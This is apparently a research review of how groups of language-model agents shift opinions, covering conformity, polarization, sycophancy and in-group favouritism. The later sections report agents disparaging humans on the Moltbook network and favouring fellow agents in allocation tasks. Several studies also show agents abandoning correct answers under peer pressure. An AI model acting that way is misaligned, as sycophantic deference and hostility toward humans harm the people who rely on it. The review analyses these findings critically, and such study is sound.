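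Agents also heard few new arguments in these debates. In the balanced scenario, only about 55% of the sentences that Llama agents used to persuade others were unique. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) adds that the agents had no distinct personalities and that any agent could meet any other, both of which probably made agreement easier.

Models have biases on other topics too. Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, had models exchange opinions about whether to give something full, partial or no funding, and found tendencies towards consensus, caution and ethical concerns. A general tendency towards caution could easily look like the cautious version of the risky shift, even if the group's initial lean didn't cause it.

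Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, reported strong agreement between pairs of Llama 3.2 3B agents that debated 362 contentious topics from an online forum. One agent played an analyst who relied on evidence and the other an ethicist who relied on values. The average cosine similarity of their final positions was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are in meaning, with a maximum of 1. Two texts about the same subject can score highly while taking opposite sides, so these scores don't establish that the agents agreed. They also don't show the direction in which the agents moved.

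The agreement depended on the agents' roles. Reza also ran pairs of agents on a different model, gpt-oss-20B. When these agents played contrarians, their final positions varied much more, though a moderator told to build consensus brought the positions closer together.

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, again used the ship of Theseus but limited who could talk to whom. They built networks with five levels of homophily, the tendency of agents to be linked to others who share their opinion, and varied the size of the minority from half of the population to a tenth. Agents converged more easily when the network linked them to agents with the opposing opinion, while high homophily could prevent the two sides from converging. The results also depended on the model and on whether agents knew their neighbours' opinions.

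The program's rules make this study a poor test of group polarization. When two agents held the same opinion, the program left both unchanged whatever they said, so like-minded agents couldn't become more extreme together. When an agent rejected an argument, the program moved it one step away from the other agent's opinion. An agent at 4 that rejected an argument from an agent at 2 went to 5, even if its response only supported staying at 4. Some of the movement to extremes in such a simulation therefore comes from the program rather than the model.

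### Groups that split into camps

*Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024) describes an early simulation that is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4. Its 100 agents discussed whether AI should have human rights, and whether students with a master's degree should take a job or go on to a doctorate. Twenty agents started at each of five positions. On each of ten turns, every agent read the opinions of five others and then stated its own again.

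Ohagi varied how strongly the program steered agents towards allies. When GPT-4 agents discussed AI rights in English and the steering was weak, an average of 99 out of 100 ended up saying that AI absolutely must not have rights. When the steering was strong, 55 ended at that extreme and 45 at the opposite one. The group didn't lean either way at the start, so the first result looks like drift to a default opinion, while the second is divergence.

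The divergence is due in large part to how Ohagi chose discussion partners. The rule favoured partners who were on the agent's side but more extreme. With strong steering and equal numbers at each position, an agent at +1 was about 1.5 times as likely to meet one at +2 as another at +1, and about 15 times as likely to meet one at +2 as one at −2. Agents that simply moved towards their partners' positions would therefore become more extreme.

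Ohagi's analysis of how opinions changed hints that agents did more than average their positions with their partners'. For GPT-4 in English, the best linear prediction of an agent's new position gave a weight of 0.724 to its old position and 0.526 to its partners' average. These weights add up to 1.25, but they would add up to 1 if agents were only averaging. Ignoring any constant term, a group with everyone at +1 would be expected to move to 1.25, which is what group polarization looks like. However, agents could only choose whole-number positions, and rounding 1.5 up to 2 would produce the same excess. Someone could settle this with Ohagi's data by looking only at agents whose partners were no more extreme than they were.

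In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) let the agents choose their own contacts. In each simulation, 1,000 agents, mostly running on GPT-3.5, discussed party alignment, gun control or abortion. About 40% started out neutral, and the rest were spread across both sides. By the end, the neutral share had fallen to 22.5% on party alignment, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, and the other agents had formed a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp.

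This is divergence by the definitions used here, although Piao and colleagues call it human-like polarization. Their polarization score is the average distance from neutral. The divergence depended on the network. When they replaced the agents' own choice of contacts with random or fixed links, one camp took over. When agents chose their own contacts, they increasingly separated themselves, much as Myers and Bishop had separated their participants, and by the end 48.5% to 88.3% of their interactions were with agents in the same camp.

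They also calculated a signed change for each agent, which is closer to what the theory requires. Agents moved further from neutral when their allies were more extreme than they were. But this would also happen if agents moved towards the average of their neighbours, and if everyone in a camp did so equally, the camp's average would not change. To show group polarization, like-minded agents would have to move further from neutral even when their allies were no more extreme than they were.

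*Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, with 25 runs of each. Agents with personas and assigned stances posted on a simulated forum for five rounds. The researchers also measured polarization as distance from neutral, but added a fragmentation score, which is 1 when supporters and opponents are equal in number and 0 when everyone with an opinion is on the same side.

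Small and mid-sized open models generally showed a larger rise in polarization and less fragmentation than commercial or reasoning models. Their groups became more extreme on one side, which is the result closest to group polarization. But they moved toward supporting the proposal, just as Cau and colleagues' agents came to support whatever statement they were given. Because no groups started out opposed to the proposal, a general tendency to agree explains the result equally well.

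Lin and colleagues also conclude that smaller models conform more. This is doubtful, since GPT-4o moved towards the majority in 19.45% of opportunities, the highest rate of any model. The reasoning model o1-mini did so in only 3.13%.

### How a population can reach an extreme without polarizing

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how populations of agents settle on a shared word. In each encounter, two agents each chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and all agents in a population used the same model.

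GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no preference before they interacted. Among groups that reached consensus, the share that settled on "African" rose from 59.9% for groups of three to 72.0% for groups of ten, 98.1% for groups of 100, and essentially 100% for groups of 1,000. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

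This is possible because a model's preference depends on what is in its memory. An agent with an empty memory may be neutral, but after meeting both words equally often it may slightly favour one. Flint and colleagues measured how likely the model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories, and used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly. A few chance early choices can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group they average out and the slight preference determines which word the group adopts.

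A population that moves from an even split to unanimity has become more extreme, but it had no initial lean to strengthen. The agents were also rewarded for matching each other, so they were coordinating rather than discussing an opinion. The reversals matter for experiments on discussion because the opinion a model gives when asked alone may not predict the one it gives after interacting with other agents.

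Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, offers a mathematical account of how a slight bias can become a consensus. Let *m* be the share of agents choosing one option minus the share choosing the other. Leaving out random noise, the next round's value is:

*m*(next) = tanh[(λ*z* × *m* + *b*) / *T*]

Here λ is how strongly an agent conforms, *z* is the number of other agents whose choices it sees, *b* is its own bias, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When λ*z*/*T* exceeds about 1, conformity is strong enough to turn a small bias into near-unanimity. In the small groups typical of agent debates, the change around this threshold is gradual.

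For example, if *T* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, an agent on its own picks the favoured option 55% of the time. In a group, that rate settles at about 60% if λ*z* is 0.5 and about 95% if λ*z* is 1.5.

The formula also applies when 80% of the group starts with the option the model is biased against. Below the threshold, with λ*z* at 0.5, that lean disappears and about 60% of the group still ends up with the favoured option. Above it, with λ*z* at 1.5, the lean grows to about 90%. So when conformity is strong, a group with a clear lean in either direction can get a positive signed shift without any agent hearing a reason or trying to outdo the others. With only two options, no agent can hold a more extreme opinion than another, so the measure can only detect that more agents have joined the majority.

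Okawa tested the idea with tasks in which agents saw only each other's choices, such as picking one of two symbols or assigning a job to Jane or John. At low temperatures, groups went from a weak bias to near-unanimity within a few rounds, but at high temperatures they mostly didn't. Mixing GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek weakened the consensus. In a more realistic task, ten agents recommending investments at a low temperature also quickly agreed on portfolios concentrated in the United States.

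The threshold may not explain all of this. Okawa's conformity estimates from the job task were negative for the OpenAI models, which means the agents tended to move away from the others' choices. Such a group can't cross the threshold, yet GPT-4.1 Nano agents still reached near-unanimity on that task at low temperatures. A simpler explanation is that at a low temperature, copies of one model give nearly the same answer whether or not they see the others' choices.

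### Separating drift from polarization

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) came closest to the necessary control in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*. They gave each agent one of five starting opinions and had pairs of agents discuss 12 subjects, from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. They presented each statement in a normal and a negated form, since an agent that agrees with both is responding to the wording rather than the content.

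They then modelled each change of opinion as the sum of several pulls: towards the other agent's opinion, towards a default opinion on the subject, towards agreeing with any statement, and, for the agent that spoke second, towards the first speaker's starting opinion. In most of the six models tested, the default had the strongest effect, followed by the other agent's opinion. The default largely matched the opinion the model gave when asked alone, and most of the change happened in the first one or two exchanges. Training a model on Telegram messages that expressed a particular view of climate change moved where discussions ended up, which is good evidence that the model's own opinion was driving the outcome.

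However, Brockers and colleagues' model of opinion change can't detect group polarization. In the model, the pull between two agents is proportional to the gap between their opinions, so two agents that both stand at +1 have no effect on each other. If discussion moved both to +2, the model could account for the shift only as the effect of a default or a readiness to agree. It would need another term for movement in the direction that both agents already lean.

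Piao and colleagues paired agents that held the same opinion. After one agent tried to persuade the other, right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left, but left-leaning agents never switched to the right. This looks like drift toward a left-leaning default. The researchers assumed that agents who agree should not change their opinions, so they counted every change as an inconsistency. This would include a move from +1 to +2, which group polarization theory predicts.

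They then had agents check their own messages and opinions for consistency and rewrite them if necessary. Large populations still split into two camps, now of similar size, so a left-leaning default can't fully explain the split. But the check may also have made like-minded agents less likely to strengthen their views.

A better control would use two groups with mirror-image opinions on the same question. Suppose one group's average goes from +1.0 to +1.7, a change of +0.7, while the other's goes from −1.0 to −0.9, a change of +0.1. Half the sum of the changes, 0.4, is the drift that both groups share. Half the difference, 0.3, is the average signed shift, which measures movement in the direction each group already leaned. Someone who looked only at the second group would conclude that discussion had made it slightly more moderate.

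Even this could hide some polarization, because a default may pull harder on agents that are further from it. If the default were +1, the group at +1 would stay still and the group at −1 would move towards it, so the average signed shift would be negative even without discussion. Researchers therefore also need matching groups whose agents answer again without hearing from others, and should subtract the shift in these silent groups from the shift in the groups that talked. If agents in the silent groups write out their opinions as often as the others do, the subtraction also removes the effect of repetition that Brauer and colleagues found in people.

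Researchers can rule out the conversion of dissenters as the cause of a shift by starting every agent in a group at the same moderate position. Conformity then gives no agent a reason to move, so any shift must come from something else in the discussion. Researchers should measure these starting positions as well as assign them, because Brockers and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to adopt the opinion they were given.

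## Whether arguments or other agents' positions change an agent's opinion

Conformity can't move a group whose members all start at +1, but new arguments or a wish to compare well with the others might move it. Each of these causes requires conditions that groups of agents may not meet.

### What each cause needs

Sharing arguments can polarize a group only if its members know different arguments and the ones they haven't yet shared mostly support the side they already favour. In an invented example, four people discuss a proposal with six arguments for it and three against. Each person knows two of the arguments for and one of those against, and together they know all nine. If a person's opinion is the number of arguments they know for the proposal minus the number they know against it, all four start at +1. After they share all their arguments, each knows six for and three against, so all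 four move to +3.

Four copies of one model that hold the same three arguments would stay at +1 however long the discussion lasted, because no copy would have an argument that the others lacked.

The shift also depends on people adding up arguments. If they averaged them instead, counting each argument for as +1 and each argument against as −1, each person would start at 1/3 and end at 3/9, so their opinions wouldn't shift. Hinsz and Davis found that people don't average arguments, but agents might. A researcher could check by giving some agents three arguments and others nine, with the same proportion in favor.

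The persuasive-arguments account also predicts that discussion will sometimes reverse a group's lean. Suppose all four people know the same two arguments for the proposal. Each also knows one of three arguments against it, and each of the three is known to at least one person. Each person starts at +1, with two arguments for and one against, and ends at −1 after hearing all three arguments against. Social comparison gives no reason to expect this reversal, since everyone can see that the group leans in favour.

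It is less clear what an agent "knows". Copies of one model have learned the same things, but a single answer may use only a few of the arguments that the model could produce on request. If each copy uses different ones, their messages can still present arguments that the others hadn't considered in that conversation. To find out whether novelty matters, researchers could ask a model for every argument it can think of, then compare how much its opinion shifts when another agent repeats one of these arguments with how much it shifts when another agent offers one that is missing from the list.

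Social comparison requires an agent to learn the others' positions, regard one direction as admirable, and want to compare well with them. The account also assumes that people underestimate how far others share their view, a mistake that copies of one model may not make. A copy that guessed the others' opinions from its own would usually be right, so it would usually learn nothing new from seeing their positions. An experiment should therefore have agents predict each other's positions before they see them.

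### Adding a cause as an instruction

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to test several causes of group polarization directly. Their method, RePair, runs a simulation twice with the same model, background wording and starting conditions. In one run, every agent's profile ends with an extra sentence describing a possible cause. The difference between the runs is the estimated effect of that sentence.

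In the polarization simulation, Liu and colleagues assigned four agents ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3. The agents discussed one question until they agreed, then each gave a new rating. The researchers repeated this with eight prompt wordings for each of three models, making 24 configurations.

Without an extra sentence, the groups didn't polarize. Their average moved by −0.09 points, and in 21 of the 24 runs it ended between 1 and 2. Given how much the runs varied, the true average shift probably lies between about −0.3 and +0.1, so any polarization was small. The agents seem to have compromised. The request to reach agreement doesn't explain this on its own, because Moscovici and Zavalloni also asked their French students to agree, and those students did polarize.

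| Cause | What the added sentence tells the agent | Predicted effect on the shift | Measured effect | Speaking turns per run (2.5 without a rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments | It agrees more easily with arguments it hasn't heard before | Increase | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| Value expression | It would rather speak its mind than end up in the middle | Increase | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| Fact-or-opinion framing | The question is one of fact | Increase | −0.03 | 2.8 |
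| Involvement | It cares about the question | Increase | −0.08 | 3.8 |
| Conformity pressure | It would rather not hold the group up | Decrease | −0.23 | 2.3 |

Liu and colleagues count only the effect of conformity pressure as established, because its 90% interval excludes zero. The published figures imply an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.43 points for conformity pressure, in the predicted direction, and −0.02 to 0.40 for persuasive arguments. Because the second interval barely includes zero and the two are so similar, these results don't show that only conformity affects agents.

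A bigger problem is that RePair adds each cause as an instruction, and telling an agent that it agrees more easily with new arguments doesn't give it any new arguments. The discussions also averaged only 2.5 turns, so on average at least one of the four agents said nothing. Even the persuasive-arguments account would predict little change in opinion when so little is said.

Another of Liu and colleagues' simulations shows how misleading such instructions can be. Agents decided how much to give to a shared fund, and one sentence told them that they tended to do what the people around them had been doing. The sentence raised contributions, as a theory of imitation would predict, but it raised them even in the first period, from 5.7 credits to 7.3, when the agents had not yet seen anyone else's contributions and so could not have been imitating them.

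RePair did not test social comparison, in which someone wants to be a little ahead of the group. The conformity sentence instead describes someone who doesn't want to delay the group.

Assigning initial opinions also causes problems. A person at +2 usually has reasons for that position, but an agent may have only the number. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that about half of the simulated citizens changed sides when their assigned starting position was not restated. Restating it in one line greatly reduced this. Removing the agents' own earlier messages restored the movement, but removing a like-minded peer's messages did not, so the agents' own messages had kept them in place. How far an agent moves in a discussion may therefore depend on whether it has written down its opinion, regardless of what the others argue.

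### Separating answers from the reasons for them

Cau and colleagues found that agents in debates often end up agreeing, but most debates present positions and arguments together. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) partly separated the two. Five GPT-4o agents independently answered questions from MMLU-Pro. On the 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent then answered again in three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing those answers with their reasoning.

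Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. So most of the changes that people would attribute to discussion in an ordinary debate could have happened without it. More than half of the agents that changed their answers after seeing the others' had also done so when alone, though not always to the same answer.

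Hao and colleagues isolated the influence of other agents by looking only at cases in which the agent had kept its answer when alone. In 29.3% of these cases, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the answers without reasoning. In another 14.9%, it switched only when it also saw the reasoning. Positions therefore appear to have caused about twice as many changes as arguments.

That comparison is biased towards positions, however, because Hao and colleagues attributed every switch after a bare answer to the position. Some of those agents might also have switched after seeing only the argument for that answer. The study didn't test arguments alone, so it's unclear how many would have.

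The share of answers that changed without peers ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. It also depended on the request, as GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its GPQA-Diamond answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Without a control in which agents are asked again with no peers, researchers can easily mistake the effect of being asked twice for the effect of other agents.

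Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, included the missing condition. They tested three small open-weight models on questions about knowledge, values and safety, some of which had no correct answer. An agent saw its peers' full messages, only their final answers, only their reasoning, or no messages. They then measured how much the probability of a disagreeing peer's answer had risen relative to that of the agent's own answer.

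Overall, the reasoning influenced agents more than the bare answer did, although the effects differed between models. This is the best evidence so far that arguments influence agents independently of positions, but it is weaker than it looks because the agents could probably still tell what their peers thought. Batra and colleagues created the reasoning-only condition by removing the line that stated the final answer, and reasoning that leads to option B usually makes it obvious that the writer chose B.

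Agents that changed their answers in the debate had often settled on the new answer before writing any reasoning. Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer as soon as they had read the messages. Among the Qwen3.5-9B agents that changed their answers in the debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. The other two models showed the same pattern, though Llama's gap was smaller. The explanations that agents write after changing their minds may therefore justify a choice that the messages had already determined, so they are a poor guide to which argument had an effect.

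### The number and quality of arguments

If agents weigh the reasons in an argument, a good argument should persuade them more than a bad one. Hao and colleagues tested this by having a single peer give GPT-4o a wrong answer, and they varied the support for that answer. They chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed susceptible, then gave the same material to two other models. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

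| What the peer provides | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that doesn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models were most likely to adopt an answer that came with plausible reasoning about the question, as the persuasive-arguments account would predict. But GPT-4o was also more likely to adopt an answer that came with empty text in the style of an argument, while the same text made DeepSeek more resistant. Part of the effect of arguments on GPT-4o may therefore come from the appearance of reasoning. The plausible arguments were also about 100 tokens longer than the empty ones, which may explain some of the difference between their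 effects.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, compared how the number of debaters and their quality influenced a neutral GPT-4o agent in more than 2,500 debates on subjects such as basic income and the death penalty. Debaters argued for assigned sides, and after each of three turns the neutral agent chose the most persuasive debater to support. Some debates had two debaters against one, and others had a larger model against a smaller one, on the assumption that larger models argue better.

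When the debaters' models were the same size, the neutral agent supported the side with two debaters in 62–65% of turns. When both sides had the same number of debaters, it supported the larger model in about 67% of turns. It also supported a single larger model over two smaller ones in about 62% of turns. Model size explained 16.7% of the variance in the neutral agent's choices that other factors left unexplained, and the number of debaters explained 6.8%.

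Chance could produce the larger side's advantage, which Choi and colleagues interpret as conformity. A neutral agent that picked one of three debaters at random would support the side with two debaters 67% of the time. If GPT-4o chose between individual debaters, as the protocol describes, the result isn't evidence that the majority influenced it. The larger model's success is much harder to attribute to chance, since an agent choosing at random would pick a lone debater only 33% of the time.

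This still doesn't separate the effect of arguments from the effect of positions. Each extra debater added both a supporter and more speeches, and larger models may differ in fluency as well as in the strength of their reasons. The neutral agent also wasn't a member of a like-minded group. Choi and colleagues describe one debate as group polarization, in which the larger side's speeches went from calling for balance to demanding the abolition of elite education. But the debaters had instructions to argue for that side, so their speeches may have become more extreme without any change in their opinions.

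The position an agent reports can differ from what it writes. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026), 50 agents running Llama 3.2 discussed four political subjects for ten rounds. Up to ten of them always strongly supported one side, at +2, while the rest started between −1 and +1. Every agent saw the others' positions and justifications, and could move by one point per round.

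As the number of committed agents rose from zero to ten, the other agents' average opinion shift on AI safety regulation rose from 0.02 to 1.49. Their justifications also came to resemble those of the committed agents, even in simulations where their opinions moved only moderately. Berjawi and colleagues conclude that wording converges faster and more completely than opinions.

The evidence for that comparison is weak. The researchers measured the similarity of the texts only in the last round, so they couldn't tell whether wording or opinion changed faster, and a similarity score can't be compared directly with a five-point opinion scale. On the other three subjects, the agents also moved 0.66 to 0.78 points towards support when none of them was committed to it, which suggests a default opinion. Still, the study is a good reason not to count repeated phrases as persuasion. Brauer and colleagues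 found that people became more extreme when group members reused one another's arguments, whereas an agent may reuse an argument's wording without the argument affecting its opinion.

### Whether it matters that positions belong to someone

A position given without arguments can influence an agent even if the agent makes no social comparison. If four peers choose B, an agent may treat this as evidence for B, or may be more likely to produce text that it has just read. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tested this by repeating a wrong answer in the prompt without attributing it to anybody. One repetition changed a model's answer 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for one named speaker. Six repetitions changed it 74.7% of the time, compared with 62.7% for six speakers. The model has nobody to compare itself with when an answer is unattributed, so much of the apparent influence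 of peers on this model can be explained without social comparison.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models readily adopted an answer close to their own but hardly ever adopted a distant one. This could help a group become more extreme in small steps, such as from +1 to +2, but some agent would have to take the more extreme position first. The paper also found that ten peers often had no more influence than five.

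Other experiments varied the social stakes but kept the positions the same. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a meeting room. The prompt gave the agent a private preference for one fruit and stated, without any arguments, that the colleagues it had consulted preferred the other.

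Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the ballot was named than when it was anonymous. Five followed them more often when the vote would affect a later evaluation. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but reacted strongly to the evaluation. Since the colleagues' opinions were the same in every version, an agent that treated them only as evidence about fruit should have voted the same way each time.

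This is the closest that existing experiments come to the motive in the social-comparison account. Social comparison predicts that an agent surrounded by others who mildly prefer bananas will prefer bananas more strongly than they do. But these agents were conforming, and with only two options they couldn't express a stronger preference than the group's. Telling a model that its vote will affect how others assess it may also have hinted that it should go along with the group.

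*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gives more mixed results. When models' private evidence conflicted with equally strong evidence from others' choices, the models favoured their private evidence in a medical task and the others' choices in a more uncertain legal one. The paper interprets the legal result as a sign of social pressure, but the models could equally have overestimated how much the others knew.

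In Batra and colleagues' work on sources, a statement about a peer's past accuracy influenced all three models more than a description of the peer's professional status did. This also fits the view that agents treat others' positions as evidence, because an agent trying to answer correctly would have good reason to give more weight to accuracy than to status.

### Whether training for approval could replace the wish to compare well

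Many developers train their models on people's judgements of which replies are better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes a model more likely to produce replies that people approve of, so it might behave as if it wanted to look good, even if it has no self-image to protect. On the thinner reading of the causal claim, the social-comparison account needs only something that pushes an agent towards what its audience admires, and training could provide it.

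However, seeking approval and comparing oneself with others can lead to different behaviour. An agent at +1 in a group at +1 can win approval by agreeing, so a model trained to please might be the least likely to change its opinion. It would become more extreme only if it predicted that the group would reward a stronger opinion. Also, people who rate chatbots may have rewarded agreement with a user, and a model won't necessarily treat other agents as it treats users.

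The available evidence only loosely links training to conformity. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found conformity rates from 64% for GPT-4o mini to 92% for Llama 3.3 70B, with no clear relation to model capability. The paper suggests that training methods explain the differences. This is plausible, but the models also differ in architecture and training data, and comparing finished models can't separate these causes.

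Models that have gone through such training also differ in how they defer. According to *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones when someone stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, while three other models did the opposite. So if training for approval creates a motive, that motive differs between models.

A better test would train two versions of one model, one with approval as the reward and one without. Researchers would place each version in like-minded groups and tell some groups that their members admire boldness and others that their members admire caution. If approval training stands in for the comparison motive, the approval-trained agents should move further than the other version in whichever direction their group admires. If approval training only makes agents agreeable, both kinds of group should stay where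 they started.

### Crossing arguments with positions

Researchers need to vary arguments and positions independently to separate their effects. This gives four conditions. Suppose every agent in a group starts at +1 and has already given its reasons. The table shows what each account predicts after subtracting any drift towards the model's default opinion.

| What the agents see | Persuasive arguments | Social comparison |
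|---|---|---|
| Neither | No shift | No shift |
| Arguments only | A shift towards the side with more new arguments | Little or no shift |
| Positions only | Little shift, unless agents think of reasons for the positions | A shift beyond +1 if the group admires that direction |
| Both | About the same as with arguments only | About the same as with positions only |

Hao and colleagues' results show why all four conditions are necessary. Showing agents the reasoning behind other agents' answers, as well as the answers themselves, raised the share of changed answers by 3.7 percentage points. The published figures are consistent with arguments alone also adding 3.7 points, which would mean that the effects of arguments and positions add up. They are also consistent with arguments alone changing as many answers as both together, which would mean that positions had no further effect on agents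 that already had the arguments.

Batra and colleagues ran all four conditions on language models, but they measured whether an agent moved towards a peer who disagreed with it. Nobody appears to have run the crossed design on like-minded groups and measured their opinions on a graded scale, so researchers don't yet know which of the two causes, if either, would polarize agents.

Such an experiment would need stricter materials than existing ones. In the arguments-only condition, agents should receive separate points for and against, without names or conclusions, so that they can't work out who believes what. In the positions-only condition, they should see only numbers, and the researchers should compare agents that answer immediately with agents that may reason first. If positions shift opinions only when agents have time to reason, the agents are probably thinking of arguments for themselves,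 as Burnstein and Vinokur believed people do.

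## Whether agents treat humans as an out-group

Most experiments on favouritism group agents by team, colour or model family. A division between AI and humans would matter more in practice, because people give agents access to their email, files and money. On Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, some agents write about "us" and disparage humans. Whether an agent writes such posts may not show how fairly it treats people, so researchers need to test this by having agents divide something between humans and other agents.

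### Dividing points between agents and humans

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 64 agents running GPT-4o mini a version of Tajfel's allocation task and asked them to choose one of 13 columns. Column 1 was best for one recipient, column 13 was best for the other, and column 7 gave both the same amount. The recipients were either both from the agent's own group, both from the other group, or one from each. When there was one from each, a low column number favoured the in-group member.

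Wang and colleagues used three matrices that differed in how much the out-group lost when the in-group gained. Choosing column 1 gave the two recipients 12 and −21 points in one matrix, 18 and 6 in another, and 19 and −14 in the third. In one condition, they split the agents into two groups. In another, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans, though no humans took part.

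The researchers also made some agents doubt that the humans were real. Some had a notice in their profile stating that the study was simulated and that they should treat anyone described as human as a program. Others had similar doubts added repeatedly to the notes they kept in memory. The table shows how many columns the average choice moved towards the in-group member, compared with choices between two in-group members.

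| Out-group's loss for each point the in-group gains | Other group is agents | Other group is humans | Humans, but the profile denies it | Humans, with doubts in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About two points | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| One point | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| About half a point | 3.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.4 |

Agents favoured their own group when the other group was also agents, and did so more strongly when the out-group lost less as a result. The favouritism disappeared when the other group was human. Swapping the two rows of a matrix reversed the direction of the agents' choices, so they weren't just picking columns on the left.

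These matrices can't show whether agents wanted their group to get as much as possible or to get more than the other group, because an agent with either aim would choose column 1. Each agent also read in its prompt that its own outcome would depend on what others gave it. Agents may therefore have favoured their own group because they expected its members to favour them in return, which could also explain the favouritism in Tajfel's original experiments.

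### Group identity or a rule about humans

Despite the paper's title, its simplest result is that agents did not treat the other group as an out-group when they believed it was human. The difference between AIs and humans means far more than the difference between Group A and Group B, so if the agents had identified as AIs, they should have favoured AIs over humans at least as much as they favoured their own lettered group. They did not favour AIs at all. Soffer and colleagues likewise found no clear out-group effect when a model's peers were human.

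Wang and colleagues think the agents have learned from human writing to favour their own group, but have also learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only when they believe they are dealing with a human. This is plausible, since developers train models to help people and avoid harming them. But the agents' average choice between an agent and a human stayed close to column 7, so if they were following such a norm, it was to treat both equally rather than to put humans first.

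Favouritism returned when agents doubted that the humans were real, which also suggests that belief matters. However, the notice in the profile told agents to treat supposed humans as programs, so an agent that obeyed it was in much the same position as one whose recipients were all agents. Wang and colleagues also claim that uncertainty alone is enough to bring the bias back. They didn't test this, because every agent with doubts had read text arguing that the humans weren't there.

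A bigger problem is that each agent is cast as a boarding school pupil with a name, an age and interests in the printed prompts, which don't identify it as an AI. The agents therefore had no obvious AI group to be loyal to. An agent playing a schoolchild might even see being human as something it shares with the other group, as self-categorization theory allows. The word "human" may also have been a hint that fairness mattered.

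A better experiment would tell the agents that they are AIs and put both agents and humans on each team. An agent would choose between a human teammate and an AI outsider, and between an AI teammate and a human outsider. An agent loyal to its team would favour the teammate both times, while one loyal to AIs would favour the AI both times. An agent following a rule of fairness to humans would not leave the human worse off in either choice.

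The result may not extend to newer models either, because a model that doesn't favour its own group doesn't need a special rule to treat humans fairly. In Chen's experiments, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, favoured its own group based on a label alone, whereas GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly.

### Hostility on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit where agents post, comment and vote, and its rules allow humans only to watch. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) reported about 2.9 million registered agents and 1.8 million posts by 3 March 2026. The site was designed for agents running on OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to its owner's computer and messaging apps.

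Cheong, Davis and colleagues at 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first seventeen days, and it labelled 12.88% of them manipulative. This category includes anti-human posts, but also excessive flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. The researchers give no separate count for each, so the figure should not be read as the share of posts that are anti-human. When they checked the labels by hand, they disagreed with the model most often about this category, and they warn that it may include too many posts.

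One person may also have written a large share of the anti-human posts. Two accounts, probably run by the same operator, posted 5,295 messages containing the words "AI Agents United – No more humans", 4,999 of them within one minute on 31 January. If the model labelled all 5,295 as manipulative, they make up 18% of that category. Anyone measuring anti-human feeling on Moltbook should therefore count authors as well as posts.

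The posts that drew the most discussion were rarely about getting rid of humans. Cheong and colleagues took 4,943 posts with more than 50 comments each and grouped them by subject. Only 20 posts were in the group about human extinction and AI control, while 51 were in the group about emotional relationships between AIs and humans. The largest group, about how agents keep their memories, contained 294.

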